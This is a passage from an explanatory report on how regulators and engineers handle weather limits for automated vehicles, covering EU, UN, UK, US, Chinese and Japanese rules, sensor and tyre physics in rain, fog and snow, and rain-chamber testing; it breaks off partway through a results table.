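The weather limits also go into the operating manual, and the Commission gives "no snow" as an example of an environmental condition to include. The manufacturer submits the manual with its application, and the authority annexes it to the approval certificate. The vehicle must record the time, place and, where appropriate, reason for each minimal risk manoeuvre. An authority could use those records to count how often weather had stopped a fleet, which is a better way to test a weather limit than reading its wording.

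In Europe, Annex II lets the company choose its weather limits, but the authority has to be satisfied before it grants approval, and the company cannot then widen the limits on its own. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* is therefore half right to describe these limits as a licensed parameter and not a company's judgement. Waymo plans a service in Munich for late 2027 and could apply for an ODD that either includes or excludes Bavarian snow. Including snow would require much more evidence.

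The European rules cover only vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking, so they have no category for a car that can go anywhere. A manufacturer of a Level 5 car would have to present its territory as a predefined area, although the rules don't limit the area's size. The EU has also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the cap, starting with automated parking, but doesn't change the definition of the ODD or the duty to stop at its boundary.

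The 2026 amendment allows a vehicle using a parking system to continue without a full stop if it only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside. Driving on the open road needs a similar rule for rain that fluctuates around a threshold, but the amendment applies only to parking.

### The United Nations rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two legal texts because the member countries belong to two different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185.

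Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027.

Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its own system, and a party that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal regulator of vehicle safety.)

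*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), published in March by the law firm Sidley, summarises the draft global regulation. Under the draft, manufacturers must describe the ODD, including weather, lighting, geographic limits, road types and traffic. They must also monitor their vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards.

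In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both UN texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass and fail criteria, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A manufacturer that includes snow in its system's permitted conditions will therefore have to persuade an assessor that the system is safe in snow, and two assessors may want different amounts of evidence.

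Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs posted in July would let a manufacturer expand into a new area without changing its ODD, if the area falls within the existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. This is reasonable for a second city with the same climate, but riskier when the bounds consist of a phrase like "light snow", which could cover both dry powder in Denver and wet snow near the Great Lakes. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, so there is time to tighten the wording.

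### National and state rules

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test for particular locations and circumstances, which become part of its authorisation. The circumstances can include weather, so a manufacturer can seek authorisation for fair weather only. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to become safer overall.

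California's rules have been unusually explicit about weather. The deployment rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018 required manufacturers to disclose common conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, in which their vehicles could not drive themselves reliably, and to certify that the vehicles could not operate autonomously outside the disclosed ODD. When the department issued permits to Cruise and Waymo in 2021, it announced that Cruise's cars could drive in light rain and light fog, and Waymo's in rain and light fog. It gave no rainfall intensity for either, so the public could not tell how much rain should make a Cruise car pull over.

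The US federal government issues guidance on ODDs but has no procedure for approving them. In 2017, NHTSA encouraged developers to define and document each system's ODD, including its weather limits, and to document how they had tested the system within it (quoted by the French transport directorate DGITM, 2022). Compliance is voluntary. NHTSA opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, behavioural competencies and driverless deployment among the possible chapters. Comments are due a year later, so the guidance is unlikely to be final before late 2027. Until then, the agency's main power over weather limits is to investigate after something has gone wrong.

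China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the standard covers how a vehicle must stop, but not the weather in which it must keep driving. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

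Japan's best-known weather limit dates from November 2020, when the transport ministry approved Honda's Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams. The ministry's conditions excluded heavy rain, snow, dense fog and strong glare in which the system could not recognise the vehicles around it or its own path. This defines bad weather as weather in which perception fails, so the limit does not depend on a rain gauge. But it works only if the system detects its own failure, and an outsider cannot tell from weather records whether it did.

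### Does any regulator require all-weather driving?

These regulators require or encourage manufacturers to declare their vehicles' limits, and most also require the vehicles to stay within them. None requires a vehicle to drive in all weather.

A partial exception is that a vehicle required to stop safely at the edge of its ODD must also cope, to a small extent, with the weather just beyond it. The Commission's rules go slightly further. They require the ADS to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its ODD, and they list heavy rain as a possible cause of such scenarios. A manufacturer can avoid most of this requirement by excluding heavy rain from the ODD, but the vehicle must still be able to drive the last few hundred metres to the kerb if heavy rain begins.

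The Commission compares an ADS with manual driving only within the ODD, so a manufacturer that excludes snow from the ODD also excludes it from the safety comparison. This is fair if the vehicles stay out of snow, but if they often encounter it unexpectedly, the main comparison omits some of their most dangerous driving.

### Free choice or a required minimum

AVSC maintains that an ODD is part of a product's design and "does not lend itself to external specification", except for particular limits that authorities impose, such as a ban on driverless cars in certain zones. One argument for letting developers choose the weather limits is that vehicles with different sensors may fail in different weather, and only their developers have the data to show where. If a regulator set one rainfall limit for all vehicles, it would probably be too high for some and needlessly low for others.

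Requiring vehicles to handle a minimum range of weather could also do harm. A company whose taxis were safe in Phoenix but useless in snow would have to keep them off the road or send them out in snow before they were ready. If companies can choose their own weather limits, they can start with easy weather and expand as their evidence grows. They also have less reason to overlook or hide a weakness in sleet if admitting it would not lose them their permit.

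People who favour a minimum weather requirement can cite the rules for conventional cars. American safety standards require windscreen wipers and a defroster on every new passenger car, even one that will only be driven in Arizona. Regulators evidently consider equipment for rain and frost essential for human drivers. A narrow ODD also affects people other than the operator, such as bus passengers stuck behind a stopped taxi or a disabled person who loses their only transport when the service shuts down.

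A narrow ODD also means more emergency stops. Suppose 50 downpours a year exceed a fleet's limit, and 300 of its taxis are on the road during each one. If the operator recalls none of them in time, the fleet makes 15,000 emergency stops a year. Each stop leaves a stationary vehicle on a wet street where other drivers can't see well. A cautious limit in a rainy city may therefore increase the risk from stopping in rain, even as it reduces the risk from driving in it.

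These arguments support a minimum standard for stopping safely much better than a minimum standard for providing service. A regulator could require developers to show that every vehicle can reach a safe place in the worst weather likely to hit its city before it can get off the road. This rule would leave developers free to choose when to carry passengers, and it would address a risk to people who never agreed to it. It would need to be written in numbers, with an averaging period for rain and a measure of grip, and AVSC's lexicon provides neither.

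How many days a year a taxi service should run is a question of transport planning more than vehicle safety. The Commission's rules leave member states free to regulate the safety of local transport services. A city that wants robotaxis in winter could write a minimum number of service days into its contract with the operator. It would then have to make sure the operator did not meet that minimum by sending cars out in weather they could not handle.

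## What rain, snow and fog do to sensors and tyres

A developer choosing a weather limit can start by using physics to predict how much light or radio energy returns to a sensor through a given fog or rainfall, and the vehicle's stopping distance on a given surface. Together, these predictions show whether the vehicle can detect a hazard in time to stop for it.

The sensors differ mainly because they use different wavelengths. Visible light and lidar light have wavelengths of about a thousandth of a millimetre or less, smaller than most fog droplets. Radar waves are thousands of times longer and pass through fog almost unchanged.

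| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 0.4 to 0.7 thousandths of a millimetre | 0.9 or 1.55 thousandths | About 4 millimetres |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weak echoes from objects, false ones from droplets | Almost no effect |
| Rain | Some loss of contrast | Weaker echoes, false ones from drops and spray | Moderate loss in heavy rain, false echoes from nearby drops |
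| Falling snow | Flakes hide objects | Many false echoes | Small loss, larger in wet snow |
| Wet or dirty cover | Blurred or hidden areas | Blocked beams | A water film bends and weakens the beam |
| Weakness in any weather | No direct measurement of distance | No colour | Coarse picture |

### Cameras

The extinction coefficient, *b*, is the rate per metre at which fog, rain or snow removes light from a beam. After a distance *R*, the share of the light that remains is exp(−*bR*). In fog with *b* = 0.06 per metre, about 55% of the light from an object remains after 10 metres, and 5% after 50 metres.

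Fog also adds light to the image, because its droplets scatter daylight and headlights into the lens. If an object at distance *R* has brightness *J*, and the fog has brightness *A* and extinction coefficient *b*, the camera records *J* exp(−*bR*) + *A*(1 − exp(−*bR*)). A distant car therefore fades into the grey around it, its contrast reduced by the factor exp(−*bR*). Visibility usually means the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Since exp(−3) is about 5%, visibility is about 3/*b*. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated fogs with *b* at 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre, which gives visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

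The amount of water in the air is a poor guide to *b*, because drop size matters too. If a large drop splits into eight drops of half the diameter, the volume of water stays the same but the drops block twice as much light, so fog can hide a car while holding far less water than a rainstorm. Two showers with the same rainfall intensity can have different extinction coefficients, so an ODD limit in millimetres per hour only roughly predicts what the sensors will lose. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, raise the same objection to describing test rain by its intensity alone, and cite chamber tests in which lidar results did not worsen steadily as the rain grew heavier.

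Glare can blind a camera even in clear air. Low sun reflected from a wet road or fresh snow may be brighter than the camera can record, turning part of the image white. A shorter exposure restores detail in the bright area but darkens everything else, including a pedestrian in the shade. At night, falling snow reflects the car's headlights back into the lens.

A raindrop on a camera distorts more of the view than the same drop on a windscreen. Drivers sit more than half a metre behind the glass, so a drop blurs only a small part of their view, and they can look around it. A camera lens may be only a few millimetres wide and sit just behind its cover, where one drop can distort much of the image.

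### Lidar

Lidar light crosses the fog twice. For a surface that fills the beam, the strength of the echo is proportional to exp(−2*bR*)/*R*², where *R* is the distance to the surface and *b* is the fog's extinction coefficient. At 50 metres in fog with *b* = 0.06 per metre, the echo has exp(−6), or about 0.25%, of the strength it would have in clear air.

Range does not shrink as dramatically as signal strength, because nearer objects return much stronger echoes. Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark coat at 150 metres in clear air. In fog, the echo is equally strong at the distance where *R* exp(*bR*) = 150, which gives these ranges:

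| Extinction coefficient (per metre) | Visibility | Range at which the lidar detects the coat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal clear air) | Unlimited | 150 m |
| 0.018 | 165 m | 55 m |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 42 m |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 28 m |

The lidar loses nearly two-thirds of its range in fog that most drivers would consider light. It can still detect objects further away if they are more reflective, but in the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, it detected almost nothing beyond about 36 metres.

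Even these ranges are overestimates, because they ignore the light that fog scatters back to the sensor. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) models the received signal as the object's echo plus this backscatter. If nearby droplets return more light than the car behind them, a lidar that reports only the strongest echo will record a point in the fog and miss the car.

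Real fog is also patchy, so a single value of *b* is a simplification. A dense patch between the sensor and a car weakens the car's echo by the same amount wherever the patch lies, but it produces much stronger false echoes if it is close to the sensor. *Fog-FWL* (2026) includes 12,000 simulated frames with uneven fog. The dataset is meant for recovering hidden objects from the full waveform, which records all the returning light over time and may contain a faint echo from a car after a strong one from the fog.

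Snow and spray produce false echoes too. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, analysed lidar recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, in which falling snow accounted for 0.7% to 28% of the points in a frame. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports a cloud of false lidar points 22 metres long behind a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h. Detection software for lidar and cameras reported objects that were not there, got the sizes of real ones wrong and missed others.

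### Radar

Raindrops are large enough to weaken radar, though much less than they weaken lidar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, estimates that a 77-gigahertz radar loses about 10 decibels per kilometre in rain of 25 mm/h, while lidar loses about 35 at similar visibility. (A loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the power.) In snow falling at 10 mm/h, the survey estimates that radar loses about 6 decibels per kilometre. Wet snow causes a larger loss than dry snow.

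In clear air, a small object's radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a modest loss of signal reduces the radar's range only slightly. In that rain, a radar that can just detect an object at 150 metres in clear air would reach about 129 metres, while a lidar with the same clear-air range would reach about 79 metres.

Radar also detects raindrops. In tests for *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), they produced false detections out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. The radar detected the test object in every condition, but with the fewest data points in heavy rain, possibly because water had collected on its cover. According to the review *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), a layer of water can refocus the radar beam, while a layer of ice has no effect. Ice could therefore become a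 problem when it starts to melt.

Radar's main drawback is its coarse picture. The narrowest angle an antenna can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 4-millimetre wave and a 10-centimetre antenna, this is about 2.3 degrees, or 2.4 metres across at 60 metres. The lidar in Yang and Bos's recordings took a reading about every 0.17 degrees, or every 18 centimetres at the same distance. A radar may still distinguish a walking pedestrian from a parked van by the difference in speed, but this does not help if the pedestrian is standing still.

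### How far the vehicle must be able to see

A vehicle's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). The table assumes a half-second delay and a level road.

| Speed | Friction 0.7 | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.2 | Friction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 13 m | 22 m | 40 m |
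| 50 km/h | 21 m | 32 m | 56 m | 105 m |
| 80 km/h | 47 m | 74 m | 137 m | 263 m |

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets friction in its simulations at 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads and 0.2 for snow. Smooth ice can be nearer 0.1. Real values vary considerably with the tyres, temperature and water depth.

On dry asphalt, a taxi travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 60 metres ahead can stop with 39 metres to spare. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it has only 4 metres to spare, even if its sensors work perfectly. If the falling snow also cuts its detection range to 40 metres, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. To stop within 40 metres on that surface, it could travel at no more than about 41 km/h. On a 5% downhill slope, its stopping distance from 50 km/h on the same snow increases from 56 metres to about 72 metres.

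Steering and braking share the same grip, so their combined acceleration cannot exceed *μg*, or about 2 metres per second squared on this snow. A taxi going round a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 km/h needs 1.93 metres per second squared to stay in its lane, which leaves less than a fifth of the braking it would have on a straight road with the same snow. At 40 km/h it would keep more than three-quarters of that braking.

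Yang and colleagues simulated a car ahead braking hard on snow. A controller set for the grip of a dry road failed in half of its runs because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed, and the car left its lane. When the controller adjusted its friction and visibility settings to the conditions, it completed every run. The experiment shows the value of knowing the friction, but it gives little indication of how well a vehicle could recognise real snow, because the recognition software was trained on images from the same simulator, in which snow was a texture laid over the road.

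### Snow on and beside the road

When snow hides the lane markings, human drivers tend to follow the wheel tracks of earlier traffic, which may straddle two marked lanes. An automated vehicle that locates the buried markings to within a few centimetres can still cause trouble by keeping to them while everyone else drives half a lane to the left.

Ploughs leave unmapped snowbanks that can narrow the road, hide a child waiting to cross and change shape overnight. No sensor in the table can detect a person through a metre of packed snow, so the vehicle has to slow down near places where someone might step out.

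Grip on packed snow is often worst at junctions, where vehicles need it most, because braking and spinning tyres polish the snow into ice. A vehicle may have good grip along a street and almost none at the stop line. A friction estimate made 100 metres before the line would then be far too high.

### Estimating grip

*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) explains that a tyre's maximum grip can be observed only when the tyre is close to sliding. If a car brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared without slipping, engineers learn only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1. They can try to estimate the maximum from the tiny difference between wheel speed and road speed, but this signal is noisy and doesn't always match the grip.

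Small errors in estimating friction matter much more on slippery roads. At 50 km/h, a vehicle that uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 when the true value is 0.7 underestimates its stopping distance by less than 2 metres. If it uses 0.3 when the true value is 0.2, it underestimates the distance by 16 metres.

Ojala's method takes recorded drives, finds the moments when the tyres slipped, calculates the friction at those points and uses statistics to estimate it in between. Vehicles could then share the resulting map. In simulation, the method outperformed common techniques that estimate friction during the drive. However, a fleet of cautious taxis would rarely slip, so they would have few measurements to share. Waymo describes each of its vehicles as a mobile weather station that passes information about conditions to the rest of the fleet in its city.

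*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) describes software meant to detect slippery roads during ordinary cruising. The researchers trained it on about 30 hours of wheel speeds, accelerations and other signals from an electric car on winter tyres. Their better model recognised 92% of the snow and ice samples and 98% of the dry or damp ones. These figures may be too high, because training and test samples could come from overlapping moments of the same drive. The researchers also left out slush and thoroughly wet roads, which are among the harder cases. The system takes about three seconds to report a change, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres.

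A camera can scan the road surface before the wheels reach it, but it estimates grip from appearance, which can be misleading on black ice. The obvious approach is to use the camera for warning and the tyres for confirmation, and to slow down while the two estimates differ.

### Keeping the sensors clear

Dirt and slush on a sensor's cover can block its signal even when the air is clear, though washing may remove them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of problems with outward-facing sensors, distinguishes this contamination from water getting inside the housing, which can cause a short circuit that needs repair.

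Manufacturers can clear sensors with wipers, washer jets, compressed air or heaters that melt snow and ice. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews other options, including water-repellent coatings and a device that shakes drops off the lens with ultrasonic vibrations. It calls repellent sprays a temporary solution and finds that industrial cleaning systems work well but are hard to scale to ordinary cars.

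Cleaning has to be fast as well as thorough. The spray benchmark found that a vehicle overtaking and cutting in closely could block a sensor completely, even at low rainfall rates, and concluded that lidars need active cleaning in spray. If a jet takes one second to clear the cover, a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. Heating and washing do not remove fog or snow from the air, so a clean sensor may still have too short a range.

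### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a driverless car needs sensors other than cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in May 2021. Its engineers reportedly tried to persuade chief executive Elon Musk to keep it (Electrek, 2025).

Musk first objected that lidar was expensive and unnecessary, and in 2019 he called it "a fool's errand" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 he argued that extra sensors also made cars less safe, asking "which one wins?" if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras (post quoted by Futurism). Tesla's vice-president of AI holds that cameras capture enough information and that the remaining problem is one of AI, according to *Waymo Deploys 29 Cameras, 5 Lidars for 'Superhuman' Safety*.

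Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras may be enough for driver assistance, or for roughly matching human drivers. But he said in August 2026 that weak sensing gives a system meant to be much safer than people "a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*). He added that the sensors are "not backups to each other", because combining them gives a far better view than any one alone.

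Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai made a similar argument that month in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". Waymo had found that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. A year earlier, Thirumalai would not say directly whether camera-only cars were safe enough for public roads. He told Fortune that this depended on the whole process of building, testing and validating a system, and that companies lacked comparable safety measures.

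Musk's question raises a real engineering problem. A lidar may report a solid object in a cloud of spray while the camera shows an empty lane, and a car that brakes for every such cloud is dangerous on a motorway. Removing the lidar ends the disagreement, but if the camera fails, a camera-only car has to detect the failure from the camera's own images.

Extra sensors also help less when the weather degrades several of them at once. In fog, a car with cameras, lidar and radar has to rely heavily on radar, which has the lowest resolution of the three. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a simulated camera and lidar system, its detection score rose by only about one point out of 100, and by no more in dense fog than in light fog. Their radar faced only forwards, and the version with radar also received extra training, so the result is weak evidence for or against adding radar.

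The best argument for cameras at Level 5 is that the benchmark for Level 5 is a typical human driver. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reported that Dolgov acknowledged people can drive with just their eyes. If people can reasonably drive through a given snowfall, a good enough camera should in principle capture enough information for a car to do the same. The software would then have to interpret a poor image as well as a person does, and the lens would have to stay as clear as a wiped windscreen. Tesla has already run into a similar limit in the dark. In October 2026, Musk said that hard-to-see pets were restricting its robotaxis at night, according to Lambert's *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (2026).

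On the physics alone, a multi-sensor design has the advantage in fog and darkness, though extra sensors do not give the tyres more grip.

### How trained software responds

The formulas predict how strong a signal will be, but not how well a neural network will detect objects from it. Panwar and colleagues trained a camera-based vehicle detector on clear images and then tested it in simulated fog. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.69 in clear air to 0.56 in light fog and 0.27 in dense fog. Detectors of the same design trained on foggy images scored 0.69 in light fog and 0.65 in dense fog. The test images and extinction coefficients were the same, so the difference came from the training.

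Removing the fog from images with software before running the detector was less effective. The best method recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The method that restored the images most faithfully was no better for detection than a simple technique from 2009, so engineers cannot judge such a tool by how good its images look.

A network may also misjudge which of its sensors are reliable. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which interpret images and answer questions in words, on recordings from real fog, rain and snow. The models were poor at judging how well each sensor could detect a given object. Many chose a cautious response but could not reliably identify where the danger was. Most of the models tested were general-purpose and received lidar and radar data as pictures, so a purpose-built driving system might do better.

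Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors on the Michigan recordings of real snow. All five had been trained in clear weather, yet they found cars more reliably as the snowfall became heavier. Filtering out the flakes raised the scores by a further 6.7% on average, so the falling snow was impairing detection, but the upward trend remained. A second dataset, from Canada, showed the same trend.

Snow lying on the cars probably explains this. In heavier snowfall, each car returned more lidar points. Smooth paint can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, whereas snow scatters it in all directions, and a thick layer also makes the car bigger. Simulations that add only falling flakes omit this effect and typically predict that detection will get steadily worse as snowfall increases. Yang and Bos labelled only cars, because other road users were too rare in the recordings, and have not yet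 tested whether snow makes a pedestrian easier or harder to detect.

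## Tests in rain chambers and on closed tracks

On a closed site, testers can put a dummy in front of the sensors, switch on artificial rain and repeat the measurement as often as they like, instead of waiting for a pedestrian to appear in bad weather. They can also measure the same scene in dry air, so any difference comes from the water. Xia and colleagues note that nobody can schedule real rain or reproduce it at a chosen intensity, and that it is still hard to simulate what bad weather does to sensors. Artificial rain wets real sensors, covers and housings, but sprayed water differs from natural rain in ways that can change the results.

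### The main facilities

| Facility | Length under rain | Rainfall intensity | Visibility in the densest fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAVIN, France | 30 m | 10 to 180 mm/h | 10 m |
| CARISSMA indoor hall, Germany | 50 m | Up to 104 mm/h | 6 m |
| CARISSMA outdoor track, Germany | 28 to 112 m | 10, 25 or 50 mm/h | Rain only |
| Jtown, Japan | 200 m | 30, 50 or 80 mm/h | 15 m |

PAVIN belongs to Cerema, a French public agency. RISE's *Test Sites*, which documents the sites used by the European research project ROADVIEW, describes the PAVIN chamber as 5.5 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, with room for vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. The hall at CARISSMA, a research centre of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt (THI), produces drops up to 7 millimetres across and has enough room for driving tests, according to THI's *Rain system*. JARI's *Specific Environment Area* describes Jtown, which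 has three full lanes and a lamp that imitates low sun.

A rain chamber can be shorter than a vehicle's stopping distance. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a car at 48 km/h needs about 51 metres to stop on very slippery wet asphalt, assuming a one-second reaction time. PAVIN is too short for a test at that distance, and the rain in CARISSMA's hall extends only 50 metres. Testers can measure the loss of signal over a shorter distance and extrapolate, or test outdoors.

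CARISSMA's outdoor track has only 20 sprinklers, so heavier rain covers less ground. According to RISE's *Rain Validation*, the sprinklers wet 112 metres of track at 10 mm/h, 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h. ROADVIEW's researchers placed targets up to 109 metres from the sensors. At the highest setting, a lidar beam aimed at the furthest target would pass through rain for only about a quarter of the way, so the test would understate how much a real downpour weakens the reflected signal.

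### A typical experiment

Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection with Automotive Radar*, measured how well a radar and a lidar detected a pedestrian dummy in CARISSMA's hall. They mounted both sensors on a test vehicle that they could turn to vary the angle. They recorded for five seconds at each setting without rain, in rain of 16 mm/h and 98 mm/h, and in fog. For the radar, they counted only recurring detections so that echoes from raindrops would not inflate the total. This is a sensible way to test whether radar can detect the dummy, but it discards the false detections that could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

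Tests with a moving target need more equipment. For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, researchers kept the sensors still and used a white Audi Q2 as the moving target. They tracked the car with an indoor positioning system, so they could separate its echoes from those of the rain.

Experiments like these help testers find thresholds and explain failures. If a lidar detects the dummy at 16 mm/h but not at 98 mm/h, the tester can try rain rates in between. Wiping the sensor's cover and measuring again would show whether the problem was water on the cover or in the air. Testers can also use chambers to compare sensors, or two versions of the same software, fairly because each faces nearly the same conditions.

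Weihmayr and colleagues consider repeatability more important than any difference between artificial and natural rain. That is reasonable for comparing two sensors side by side, but harder to defend when a developer uses a chamber to set a weather limit for real streets, because a chamber setting of 50 mm/h then has to be equivalent to natural rain at 50 mm/h.

### How much rain actually falls

ROADVIEW measured the rain at two of the sites and found large differences from the settings. These are the figures as Xia and colleagues report them, with the percentage differences added:

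| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured mean (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA outdoor | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA outdoor | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA outdoor | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

Most of these errors make a system look better than it is. A developer whose vehicle copes with CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting might let it drive in 50 mm/h of real rain, although the test covered only about 31 mm/h. Two laboratories could also publish conflicting results "at 50 mm/h" just because one had 25% more rain than the other.

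Part of the explanation may be how operators calculate rain intensity. Cerema divides the flow of water from its pump by the area under the nozzles, so water that lands outside that area would still count as rain. ROADVIEW's researchers checked the outdoor track by collecting water over a known area for 30 minutes and weighing it (one litre per square metre is one millimetre of rain). This gives a reliable average for one spot, but it does not show the bursts and gaps that a sensor would encounter within seconds.

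Publishing the measured conditions along with the sensor data would let other engineers judge a test for themselves. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes a dataset from CARISSMA's outdoor track with measurements of rainfall intensity, drop sizes, wind and visibility, as well as data from two lidars, a radar, a camera and a thermal camera. In *The Rain Test Domain*, Feichtinger (2025) explains that engineers at the Digitrans outdoor rain plant, which has a wetted area of 600 square metres, also measure drop sizes and how evenly the rain falls.

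Engineers can also use known rainfall to train a vehicle to estimate rainfall from its own sensor data. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) compared rain measurements with data from a car's roof-mounted lidar, recorded while the car was parked and while it was moving in a Japanese rainfall simulator that can produce up to 300 mm/h. A vehicle that could estimate rainfall this way would not have to rely on a gauge at the airport to determine whether it had left its operational design domain (ODD).

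### Why heavier rain can look easier

A rain chamber can match the intensity of natural rain without matching the speed or size of its drops. Drops that fall half as fast stay in the air twice as long, so the same intensity puts twice as much water between the sensor and its target. If the drops are also half as wide, the same amount of water blocks twice as much light, and the extinction coefficient is four times as high as in natural rain.

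Drops are more likely to fall too slowly in a chamber with a low ceiling. A drop that starts from rest at 2.2 metres, the height of the PAVIN chamber, hits the ground at no more than 6.6 metres per second, while large natural raindrops fall at about 9 metres per second. Nozzles can make up some of the difference by spraying downwards.

Drop size also helps explain an odd result from PAVIN. In a 2021 experiment reviewed by Xia and colleagues, Montalban and colleagues exposed lidars to artificial rain of 20 to 120 mm/h. The number of lidar points on the target fell at the medium and high settings but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. Judging by rainfall rate alone, someone might conclude that lidar works better in extreme rain than in heavy rain. Montalban and colleagues attributed the recovery to a change of nozzle configuration between settings, which altered the drop sizes, the spray pattern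 and where the rain fell. If the drops were twice as wide, rain at 120 mm/h would block no more light than rain at 60 mm/h with the smaller drops, and it would block less if the larger drops fell faster.

In another experiment in the same review, Choe and colleagues tested lidar in rain of 20 to 40 mm/h. The echoes weakened as the rain intensified, but the number of points barely changed, so a tester who counted only points would have missed the early loss of signal.

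### Matching artificial rain to real rain

Xia and colleagues, most of them at Tongji University in Shanghai, developed a method in 2026 for working out which real rainfall a chamber reproduces. They scored whole test paths, because a vehicle driving through a chamber passes through a series of slightly different showers. The method has five steps:

1. Build a reference library of real rain. The researchers recorded more than 10,000 one-minute samples over a year in Zhengzhou, at up to 20 mm/h. Their instrument, a disdrometer, uses a laser to measure the size and speed of each drop, and sorts the drops into a grid of 32 sizes by 32 speeds.
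2. Measure the artificial rain. They took readings at 45 points, five across and nine along, in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres under three nozzles. The facility was on its "drizzle" setting.
3. Score each point for realism. They compared its grid with the average grid for real rain of similar intensity, and deducted marks for combinations of size and speed that were missing from the real rain or far more or less common there. A perfect match would score 1.
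4. Calculate an equivalent rainfall for each path, giving the realistic points more weight. For example, if one point has 10 mm/h and a realism of 0.6, and another has 20 mm/h and a realism of 0.2, the equivalent is (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 12.5 mm/h instead of the simple average of 15.
5. Compare the effect on a sensor. They placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the number and brightness of the points on it with recordings of the same type of lidar and dummy in real rain. If the results differed, they widened the margin of error.

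They applied this to five paths along the lane and to a sixth between Paths IV and V, where they estimated the rain from the neighbouring paths.

| Path | Mean rainfall (mm/h) | Equivalent real rain (mm/h) | Realism | Number of lidar points on the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | Higher than in real rain |
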